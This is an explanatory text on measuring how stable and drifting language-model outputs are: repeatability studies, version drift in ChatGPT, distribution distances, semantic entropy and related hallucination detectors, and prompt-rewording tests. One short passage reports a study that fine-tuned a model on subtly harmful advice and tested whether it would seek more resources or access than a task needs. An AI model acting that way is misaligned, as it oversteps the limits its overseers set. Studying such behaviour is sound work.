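Sarkar mainly studied how reliable such measurements are. A model was asked to read a prompt and list its parts. One prompt, for handling support tickets, contained a marked rule named "urgency_assessment" with a priority of 2, followed by an instruction to rate each ticket's urgency as high, medium or low. The model should list the marked rule and may add parts it infers from the unmarked text. Sarkar sent each of 22 prompts to a model two to five times and computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets of part names.

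In the next table, "kept its rank" is the share of bootstrap samples in which the model held the same place in the ranking. Each sample is a random redraw of the prompts, and every model was scored on the same draw. The last column gives the average share of the marked parts that the model found.

| Model | Prompts | Overlap (95% interval) | Kept its rank | Marked parts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
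| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 (0.89–1.00) | 68% | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) | 68% | 0.94 |
| Mistral Large 3 675B | 19 | 0.80 (0.73–0.86) | 48% | 0.84 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 (0.66–0.87) | 27% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 0.76 (0.65–0.85) | 47% | no data |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 (0.47–0.89) | 48% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 (0.49–0.66) | 86% | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18 | 0.39 (0.25–0.54) | 99% | 0.60 |

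Only last place in the ranking is firm. GPT-OSS 120B stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the four models in the middle kept their places in fewer than half. MiniMax M2.1 is first because of three prompts, so the data are not enough to determine whether it or Gemma is the most repeatable.

The ranking also depends on how the analyst handles duplicates. Sarkar collected the data in several rounds, and some combinations of model and prompt appeared in more than one. An analyst could reasonably prefer either the round with the larger budget or the earliest round, but switching between these rules changed the figures for four of the eight models. The share of combinations in which every run listed the same parts was 27.6% under one rule and 20.5% under the other.

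Sarkar tried to find how many runs it took for the number of parts to settle within a set tolerance. The documentation described this tolerance as relative, but the code applied it as an absolute number. Of 98 combinations, 50 settled before the last run with the absolute tolerance and 80 with the relative one.

Sarkar then sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In 19% of cases, the outputs had the same number and kinds of parts but gave them different names. In 49%, they differed in the number of parts or the mix of kinds, and in 31%, the names matched but details such as line positions did not. Standardising the names would therefore remove less than a fifth of the drift. The overlap measure compares only names, so it can equal 1 even when the details disagree.

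Most parts in these prompts carried explicit marks that the model only had to copy. In a second experiment, Sarkar gave 11 models 19 real prompts without marks, and the average overlap fell to 0.22. Standardizing the format of the names raised it only to 0.25. The two experiments used different prompts and mostly different models, so the missing marks may not explain the whole drop.

The models with more repeatable structure did not always find more of the marked parts. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more repeatable than Ministral 3 8B but found 84% of the marked parts, compared with 94% for Ministral 3 8B. MiniMax M2.7 found all of them despite an overlap of only 0.70. Across the seven models with data, the correlation between repeatability, measured by overlap, and the share of marked parts found was 0.76, but it fell to 0.28 without GPT-OSS 120B, which was poor at both. Seven models are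 too few to establish how closely repeatability and correctness are related in general.

The provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks, so nobody can now repeat the study as Sarkar ran it. Others can still check most of the analysis using the 293 saved outputs.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The same measures can compare two versions of a model, or one service on two dates. The best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It measured drift by the mismatch rate, the share of prompts on which the two versions of a model gave different extracted answers.

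On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Random variation between runs therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of a model's answers change. On a set of medical exam questions, the June version of GPT-3.5 scored only 0.8 percentage points lower than the earlier version, but 27.9% of its answers were different. Many of those changes cancelled out in the score because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

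In the code-writing test, whether GPT-4 got worse or better depended on whether Chen and colleagues scored its raw output or the extracted code. In March, 52% of its programs ran and passed their tests exactly as the model returned them, but in June only 10% did, because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code that made it invalid as a program. With the marks removed, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the service had become worse only for users who ran its output unedited.

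The study's result on prime numbers was more controversial. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, pointed out that the test contained only primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so accuracy could have collapsed without any loss of ability. In a version of the study with equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June model called 98.7% of the numbers composite. A mismatch rate would have captured the change in behaviour without measuring ability.

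### Comparing distributions of answers

When each version of a model answers a question many times, comparing individual runs is a weak test of drift. For example, a model might answer 1932 in 60% of runs on Monday, 1934 in 30% and 1930 in 10%, and by Friday the shares of 1932 and 1934 might have swapped. The majority answer would then have changed from the wrong year to the right one, 1934. But a random Monday run and a random Friday run would disagree 63% of the time, only slightly more than the 54% for two Monday runs.

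Comparing the shares directly shows the change more clearly. The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and equals 0.3 here. IBM's *Output drift evaluation metric* (2025) compares a model's current output with a baseline using this distance and the overlap between the two distributions.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p and q are the shares on the two days and m = (p + q)/2, then

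JS = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. For Monday and Friday it is about 0.07. The formula also works on words. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) applied it to the words in short comments to see whether chatbots gave similar reasons for the same judgment.

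The population stability index comes from the monitoring of credit scores, and Żatuchin recommends it for comparing brand mentions in two time windows:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

The index for Monday and Friday is 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift, but the rule is meant for large samples. Even if the model has not changed, the index averages roughly (k − 1) × 2/n, where k is the number of possible answers and n is the number of runs on each day. With three answers and ten runs a day, that average is 0.4, so 0.42 is no evidence of a change. With a thousand runs a day, the average would be about 0.004.

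The index also becomes infinite if an answer appears on one day but not the other, which happens often in small samples. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite, so it is safer when some answers are rare. For either measure, a permutation test gives a fairer threshold than a rule of thumb. The tester pools the answers, shuffles them into two groups many times, and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

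### Same-day repeats as the baseline

A difference between two dates counts as drift over time only if it exceeds the difference between runs on the same date. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this check a null test. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice, and the share of safe answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest shift that the test could reliably detect ranged from about 3 points for one model to about 11 for another. If such a test finds no drift, any drift was probably too small for the test to detect reliably in that model.

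The baseline has to match the later comparison in every condition except the date. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. For the Claude and Gemini chatbots, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Across all five configurations, runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day.

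One day of news is unlikely to change a judgment of events from months or years ago. Vasilyev shuffled the items every day but used the same order for both runs within a day, so the new order probably caused the jump between same-day runs and runs one day apart. For all the chatbots except Mistral's, the difference then grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap widened from one day to 25. Using the same-day figure as the baseline would count the effect of order as drift over time. Shuffling the items before every run would avoid this.

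Scores can also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no overall trend, but daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of the variation in the average score, with a range of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A baseline from Monday morning could therefore differ from a measurement on Saturday night even if the model is the same. Comparisons are safer when both periods use the same hours and days of the week.

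Averages over a month can also hide sudden changes. Almost all of Mistral's drift in Vasilyev's data came from a single step on 27 September, when the chat service moved to a new system, although the drift seemed to rise steadily. The average length of its comments on presidential actions went from 31 to 90 characters, and its confidence fell by about one point out of five. Two runs on the same day agreed better after the change than before, so the service would have looked more stable from same-day repeats alone. Plotting each day's average shows whether a change was sudden or gradual.

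Changes to hosted models are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model assigned, which reveals small changes at little cost. The checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. The method works only where a provider shares those probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change affects the answers users care about.

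### Drift between versions

Drift between named versions is usually larger than drift under one name. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, scored three successive generations of four open model lines on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.22 points in a simulation with no real change. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Some generations differed in size, so the figures show how much scores change when a user upgrades, but not why. They are still a good reason to repeat a test after every upgrade.

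Whether such a test finds anything can depend on the settings. Kaplan trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and another on a mixture in which three quarters of the advice was subtly harmful, then asked both whether they would take more resources or access than a task needed. The share of safe answers differed by 30.4 percentage points with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.2 points with it switched on, which is within the noise.

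## Measuring agreement in meaning

If a model writes ten paragraphs in separate runs on why a bridge closed, nearly all the texts will differ, so stability depends on how many different reasons they give. Semantic entropy groups the outputs by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. The ten answers about the bridge's opening year make a good test case because anyone can check the grouping by eye.

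### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
3. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
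4. Add up the probability of each group.
5. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

A second model does the entailment test. It can be a small classifier trained for the task or a general language model that receives the question and both answers and outputs "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The test must include the question, because "1932" alone is not a claim and so cannot entail "The bridge opened in 1932." Testing both directions distinguishes a detailed answer from a vaguer one, since "It opened on 4 May 1932" entails "It opened in 1932" but the reverse does not hold.

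The simplest version of step 4 only counts. If N is the number of answers, the probability of a group C is the share of answers in it, and the entropy follows from those shares:

P(C) = (answers in C) / N

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

The bridge answers fall into three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their terms in the sum are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising e to that power gives about 2.5, so the answers are as spread out as if they had 2.5 equally common meanings. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have a semantic entropy of 2.30 nats.

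The denominator is worth checking before programming the formula, because *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) both print the count version with the number of groups in place of the number of answers. In the bridge example, dividing by the number of groups would give "shares" of 2, 1 and 0.33 and a negative entropy, which is impossible.

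Farquhar and colleagues use high semantic entropy to flag confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run, unlike self-consistent errors.

### Using the output probabilities

Some models also return the probability of each token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, and a group's probability is the sum over the different texts in it, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1:

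P(C) = Σ_{s in C} p(s) / Σ_{all sampled s} p(s)

Suppose the four wordings that give 1932 have probabilities that add up to 0.42, the two that give 1934 add up to 0.24, and "1930" has 0.04. The total is 0.70 because the model could have written other texts that never came up. Dividing by 0.70 gives 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06, and the entropy is 0.84 nats. This is lower than the entropy calculated from counts because 1930 came up in one of the ten runs, a larger share than the probability the model gave it.

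A text's total probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer texts tend to score lower even if the model's uncertainty about the meaning is the same. Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a total of 0.33, while ten give 0.11. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 in both cases. They report that this works in practice but has little theoretical justification. They also found that the count version, which needs only the text of the answers, performs about as well.

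### Counting contradictions

Semantic entropy gives one number for a whole set of answers. To find out which statement in an answer is doubtful, a tester can compare each statement with the other samples. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generated a main answer at temperature zero and 20 more at temperature 1, then scored each sentence r of the main answer by how strongly the samples S_1 to S_N contradict it:

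score(r) = (1/N) Σ_n P(contradict | r, S_n)

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

z_c and z_e are an entailment model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. If the model's classifications are clear-cut, a sentence's score is the share of samples that contradict it. With one "1932" as the main answer and the other nine runs as samples, four of the samples contradict it, so its score is 4/9, or 0.44. "1934" scores 7/9, or 0.78, and "1930" scores 1. The correct year therefore looks more doubtful than the most common wrong one.

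In another version, a language model reads each sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The two versions differ when a sample does not mention the point. The yes-or-no version should score such a sample as 1, because it does not support the sentence. The contradiction formula leaves out the neutral verdict, so its score depends on the ratio between the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, which are both low in this case.

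A measure based on contradiction can also miss differences between answers that are compatible. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) lists ten answers to the question of why the plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, including "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". Few of the answers contradict each other, so a measure based on contradiction showed low uncertainty, although most of the answers were poor. A measure based on entailment showed high uncertainty.

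### Graded similarity

Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair, and some pairs fall in between. If the question is which city had Zeus as its patron, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Lin and colleagues instead treat the m answers as a network in which the strength of the link between two answers, w_ij, is the average of their entailment probabilities in the two directions. The degree d_i of an answer is the sum of its links, including the link to itself. One measure of spread is

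U_deg = Σ_i (m − d_i) / m²

If the link between two bridge answers is 1 when they give the same year and 0 otherwise, each "1932" has a degree of 6, each "1934" has 3 and "1930" has 1. U_deg is then 0.54. Dividing an answer's degree by m gives its confidence score, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively.

A second measure works as a graded count of meanings. It uses the eigenvalues λ_k of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian, where W holds the links and D has the degrees on its diagonal:

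L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U_eig = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

When links are all-or-nothing, this count equals the number of groups, which is 3 for the bridge. If the entailment model assigned a similarity of 0.5 to every pairing of a 1932 answer with a 1934 answer, the count would fall to 2.3. Unlike semantic entropy, the all-or-nothing version does not depend on how many answers are in each group.

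Kernel language entropy combines graded similarity with entropy. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, put the similarities between answers into a matrix K, called a kernel, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues:

KLE = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

A simple kernel for the bridge example is the ten-by-ten table of similarities divided by ten. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the kernel's nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the result is 0.90 nats, the same as semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is always a special case of their measure. Raising the similarity between the 1932 and 1934 answers to 0.5 lowers the result to 0.79 nats, and raising it to 1 lowers the result to 0.33 nats.

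The kernel that worked best in their tests is more elaborate. For each pair of answers, they add up the verdicts in both directions, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. From the resulting network they build a heat kernel, K = e^(−tL), where L is the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W. The heat kernel also makes two answers similar if they are linked through a third, and t controls how far this effect reaches.

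Graded similarity works well for explanations that differ only in a detail. It works less well for exact dates, because a kernel that scores 1932 and 1934 as partly similar understates the disagreement.

All of these scores use the same samples, and most use the same comparisons, so calculating several takes little more computation than calculating one. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument for combining them into a single confidence score.

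### EigenScore

A tester who runs the model can compare the answers through its internal state. As the network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, take the hidden state of an answer's last token in a middle layer as its embedding, a numerical summary of the whole answer. For K answers they compute the K-by-K covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings and then its log-determinant:

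EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σ_i ln λ_i

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, where α = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when answers coincide. When the embeddings point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the others are close to α, so the score is low.

Suppose, in an idealised version of the bridge example, that every embedding has length 1, answers with the same year have identical embeddings, and answers with different years have embeddings at right angles. The eigenvalues are then about 6, 3 and 1, plus seven of 0.001, and the score is −4.5. Ten identical answers would score −6.0, and ten different answers would score 0.0. A nine-to-one split between two years would score −5.3 and an even split −5.2, while semantic entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.69. In this idealised case, EigenScore depends much more on how many meanings there are than on how often each one occurs.

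Scores from different programs may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 0.5. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) takes hidden states from the last layer by default, averages them over all tokens of an answer, and uses base-10 logarithms.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one run

Sampling five to ten answers to each question takes about five to ten times as much compute as generating one. Kossen and colleagues avoid this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's hidden state in a single run whether semantic entropy would be high or low.

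To train the probe, they compute the semantic entropy of many questions, using ten sampled answers for each. They then split the values into "high" and "low" at the threshold that minimizes variation within the two classes, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the hidden state. Training doesn't require the correct answers. The hidden state can come from the end of the model's answer or from the last token of the question. In the second case, a system could send the question to a person or a search engine before the model generates an answer.

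The probes detected wrong answers less well than sampling did. They also need access to the hidden states and have to be trained for a particular model. Any mistakes in grouping the training samples carry over into the labels the probes learn to predict.

Another method uses token probabilities from a single run. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy of the model's choice at each token and compares the average and the maximum with values from reliable outputs. Entropy reflects uncertainty about words, which may not affect the meaning.

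### Splitting long texts into claims

A long text usually makes several claims, and two texts can agree on some and disagree on others. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, carries two railway tracks and replaced a ferry. A second sample might also give two tracks but state a different year and omit the ferry, so neither "same meaning" nor "different meaning" describes the pair.

Farquhar and colleagues measured semantic entropy in short biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. A language model splits each biography into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer, such as "When did the bridge open?" GPT-4 then answers each question three more times. Each claim's score is the semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions for that claim. To test the method, the researchers labelled 150 claims by hand as true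 or false.

The questions are needed because regenerating a sentence can change its subject. One sample might continue a biography with the person's family and the next with their profession, and the two would count as different even if every fact in both was certain. A vague question such as "What is notable about the bridge?" can cause the same problem, because it has many true answers and so its entropy can be high without any error.

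The entropy of four answers can also take only five values (0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39 nats), so averaging over several questions helps to separate claims.

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, which takes less computation but can mix true and false claims in one score. Human annotators judged 33.1% of the 1,908 GPT-3 sentences in its test set to be only partly inaccurate. *LUQ* (2024), another measure for long texts, averages the entailment confidence over pairs of responses, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). This gives one score for the whole set of responses, which doesn't show where they disagree.

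### Grouping errors

Grouping mistakes can change semantic entropy more than a real change in the model would. The next table shows five groupings of the same ten bridge answers.

| Grouping | Shares | Semantic entropy | Equally common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording separate | three of 0.2, four of 0.1 | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| By year, with full sentences kept apart | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
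| By year | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 1932 and 1934 merged | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| All merged | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wrongly merging 1932 and 1934 cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33 nats, so the model appears nearly certain of an answer it gives in only six of ten runs. A system that accepted any answer with an entropy below 0.5 nats would accept this one. The opposite mistake, separating bare years from full sentences, raises the entropy to 1.50 nats. This kind of mistake could make the system reject an answer that all runs agree on.

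Comparison tools often score equivalent answers as different and contradictory answers as similar. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General sentence encoders, which turn each text into an embedding, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to contradictory pairs in which only the key fact differed.

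*Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs that an entailment-based grouping had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Given the sample size, the true rate could be from about 5% to 13%. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model's entailment judgments agreed with a human's grouping on roughly 80% of pairs, and an embedding method did about as well.

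Sometimes the right way to group answers depends on the purpose. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". Their method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, which is a mistake for someone who needs only the year.

The rule for merging also varies between studies. Lin and colleagues merged two answers if entailment was more likely than contradiction in both directions. This rule would merge a pair that the model scored as 85% neutral, 10% entailment and 5% contradiction in both directions, but a rule that requires entailment to be the most likely label would not.

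Long answers add a source of error when the entailment model's input is truncated. In some of its tests, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) limited this input to 100 tokens for both answers combined, so a difference after the cutoff would not affect how the answers were grouped.

### Order and chains

The order of the answers can change the groups. To save time, the standard method compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. This is safe if sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but an entailment model's results may not follow that rule.

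Suppose a lenient model judges "the early 1930s" equivalent to both "1932" and "1934", but treats the two years as different. If "the early 1930s" comes first, both years join its group and the entropy of the three answers is 0. If "1932" comes first, "the early 1930s" joins it and "1934" starts a new group. The entropy is then 0.64 nats.

*HEDGE* (2025) avoids the dependence on order by grouping all answers connected by a chain of matches. A single vague answer can then put 1932 and 1934 in the same group regardless of order, so HEDGE also uses a filter to avoid merging contradictory answers. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) first merges identical texts, then groups answers using embeddings, and applies an entailment model only to the remaining pairs. A tester can check any method by shuffling the answers a few times and grouping them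 again. If the entropy changes, the score depends partly on order.

### Better comparisons

Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much effort into the formulas that summarise the comparisons and too little into the comparisons themselves. Lin and colleagues had also found that how they measured similarity mattered more than which of their graph measures they used.

To improve the comparison, Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on sets of three answers to the same question, two correct and one wrong. Training moves the embeddings of the two correct answers closer together and the embedding of the wrong one further away. The encoder reads the question along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the text matters. Replacing the usual comparison with this encoder improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings (seven scores on each of 18 combinations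 of model and dataset). The encoder also compared 20 answers in 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, while an entailment model took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds because it has to read every pair of answers instead of reading each answer once.

The training sets never pair two wrong answers, so the encoder isn't directly trained to distinguish 1930 from 1932 when the right year is 1934. Hoche and colleagues report that it groups repeated wrong answers together. A tester who adopts the encoder should still check that it separates different wrong answers.

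*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) takes a simpler approach and adds the question to each answer before passing it to an existing encoder. Including the question seems to help only modestly. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their own encoder without the question, the average AUROC of one score fell from 0.759 to 0.742.

### Too few samples

Even with perfect grouping, ten runs often miss rare meanings, which makes the count version too low on average. If the true shares for the bridge were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy would be 0.90 nats, but estimates from ten runs would average 0.78. The number of samples also limits the score to at most 1.10 nats with three answers and 2.30 with ten, so scores from different numbers of samples are not directly comparable.

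Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the problem with a Bayesian estimator. It starts with a broad belief about the shares of K possible meanings and updates it with the observed counts c_1 to c_K:

shares ~ Dirichlet(α + c_1, …, α + c_K)

The Dirichlet distribution describes which sets of shares are plausible, and α sets how strongly the starting belief favours equal shares. With N samples, the expected entropy is

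E[SE] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ_j [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With α = 1, the bridge counts of 6, 3 and 1 give 0.91 nats if only three years are possible. If five are possible and two of them have not appeared yet, the estimate is 1.22.

Nobody knows K in advance, so Ciosek and colleagues learn how many meanings are typical from a separate set of questions and average over the possible values of K. They also use the probabilities of the sampled texts to set a lower limit on each meaning's share. In the earlier example, the texts that give 1932 had a combined probability of 0.42, so the true share of 1932 must be at least 0.42, and the estimator excludes any lower value. With a single answer, the count version always gives zero, but this estimator can distinguish a text with a probability of 0.95,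 which leaves little room for other meanings, from one with a probability of 0.05, which leaves a lot.

The estimator detected wrong answers as well as the method of Farquhar and colleagues with 41% fewer samples on average, or about six instead of ten. It can also adapt the number of samples to each question by sampling until the variance of the estimate falls below a chosen limit. The inequality in this stopping rule is printed backwards in the paper, so a program that copied it literally would stop while the estimate was still too uncertain.

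*Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) also allows for meanings that have not appeared yet. Neither method corrects grouping errors. If the entailment model puts the answers 1932 and 1934 in the same group, a better estimator gives a more precise value for the wrong groups.

### Temperature

All the sampling measures depend on temperature. Suppose a single token determines the year in an answer, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The entropy is 0.90 nats, but it falls to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.04 at temperature 2, although the model has not changed. At temperature zero the sampled answers are normally identical, and Lin and colleagues note that all their measures fail in that case.

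Other sampling settings also affect the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. In the same example, 1932 and 1934 already reach the limit, so 1930 could never appear and the entropy would be 0.64 nats. A threshold chosen under one set of sampling settings therefore needs retesting before use under another.

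## Changing the prompt and comparing the answers

To see whether rewording a question changes the answers, a tester can run two versions, such as "When did the bridge open?" and "Which year did the bridge open?", and check whether the answers differ more between versions than between repeated runs of one version. Running only the first version ten times would not show this. A tester can also ask related questions whose answers must be consistent with each other.

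### Changes that should not matter

| Change | Bridge example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Which year did the bridge open?" | "When did work on the bridge finish?" is a different question |
| Format | Quotation marks or blank lines around the question | The output may copy the odd format |
| Typos and spacing | "When did the brigde open?" | A typo can damage a number, a symbol or the word "not" |
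| Order of options | 1934, 1930, 1932 instead of 1930, 1932, 1934 | The tester may record the letter instead of the year |
| Irrelevant context | "I had coffee this morning, by the way." | "My gut says 1932" is weak evidence about the answer |

Identifying the type of rewording makes it easier to see which changes affect the answers. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reworded the prompts of 120 tasks with 26 types of change, in categories such as word form, vocabulary, syntax and discourse. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question can show whether a repeated wrong answer follows an option's content or its position.

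The tester then has to check that the correct answer stays the same. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a change if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with typos, deleted small words, or merged or split words, and three experts labelled a smaller sample. GPT-5 found only five failures, which came from damage to critical words, such as a split in "greater than" or a missing "of" in a statement about quantities.

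The experts rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and the researchers mixed in some deliberately poor ones to check that the raters used the low end of the scale. Romanou and colleagues also report an average embedding similarity of 0.96 between original and altered questions. That is weaker support, since general encoders scored contradictory answers at an average similarity of 0.91 in tests by Hoche and colleagues.

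A change to the prompt can keep its meaning and still make the evaluation unfair. When Romanou and colleagues split words with spaces in programming tasks, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". The programs failed their tests even where the logic was right.

### Distances between and within prompts

Suppose ten runs of the reworded bridge prompt give 1932 twice, 1934 seven times and 1930 once, instead of the original six, three and one. Comparing each original answer with each new one gives 100 pairs, of which 66 differ. That figure includes ordinary variation between runs, so the tester subtracts the average distance within each prompt:

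excess = d(A, B) − ½ [d(A, A) + d(B, B)]

Here d(A, B) is the average distance between an answer to prompt A and an answer to prompt B, and d(A, A) is the average distance between answers from different runs of A. In the example, the average distance is 0.60 between answers to the original prompt, as before, and 23/45, or 0.51, between answers to the reworded one. The excess is 0.66 − ½ (0.60 + 0.51), or about 0.10.

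Ten runs per prompt are too few to establish such a difference. In a permutation test, the shuffled groups show an excess at least this large about 11% of the time. With 30 runs per prompt and the same shares, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Nicholson's full results are a small example with real models. Nicholson substituted synonyms and lightly rephrased the prompts, and the table shows the average word overlap between outputs.

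| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.518 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.966 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.471 | 0.403 |

Subtracting the overlap from 1 gives a distance. For GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, the distance is 0.107 with the same prompt and 0.368 with reworded ones, so repetition alone accounts for only 29% of the distance seen with reworded prompts. At temperature 0.7, the distances are 0.482 and 0.560, and repetition alone accounts for 86%, so rewording seems to matter much less. These distances measure only differences in wording, and answers to reworded prompts may differ just because they reuse words from those prompts. Some of the prompts, such as a request for a haiku about rain, also have no single right answer.

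Rewording a prompt can also change a model's decisions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a language model at temperature zero to label scientific questions. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when all labels match. For one set of labels, two reruns of the same prompt reached 0.95 and 0.91, while an equivalent rewrite reached 0.68. Replacing the label names with neutral codes but keeping the definitions lowered kappa to 0.57. The model never used the code for "posed but open", so it had probably relied partly on the label names.

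In other cases, rewording the prompt doesn't change the results measurably more than rerunning it does. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, scored reviews of 30 papers by how many critical flaws each review caught. The scores from two alternative prompts correlated with the original scores at 0.70 and 0.76, compared with 0.68 for a rerun of the original prompt. Without the rerun, 0.70 would have looked like sensitivity to wording. But because the scores vary this much between runs of the same prompt, the test could easily miss a small effect of wording.

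*JudgeSense* (2026) subtracts a baseline in its main score for models that grade other outputs. The score is the agreement across paraphrases of a prompt minus the agreement between two runs of the same prompt. A negative score means that rewording the prompt reduces agreement more than repeating it does.

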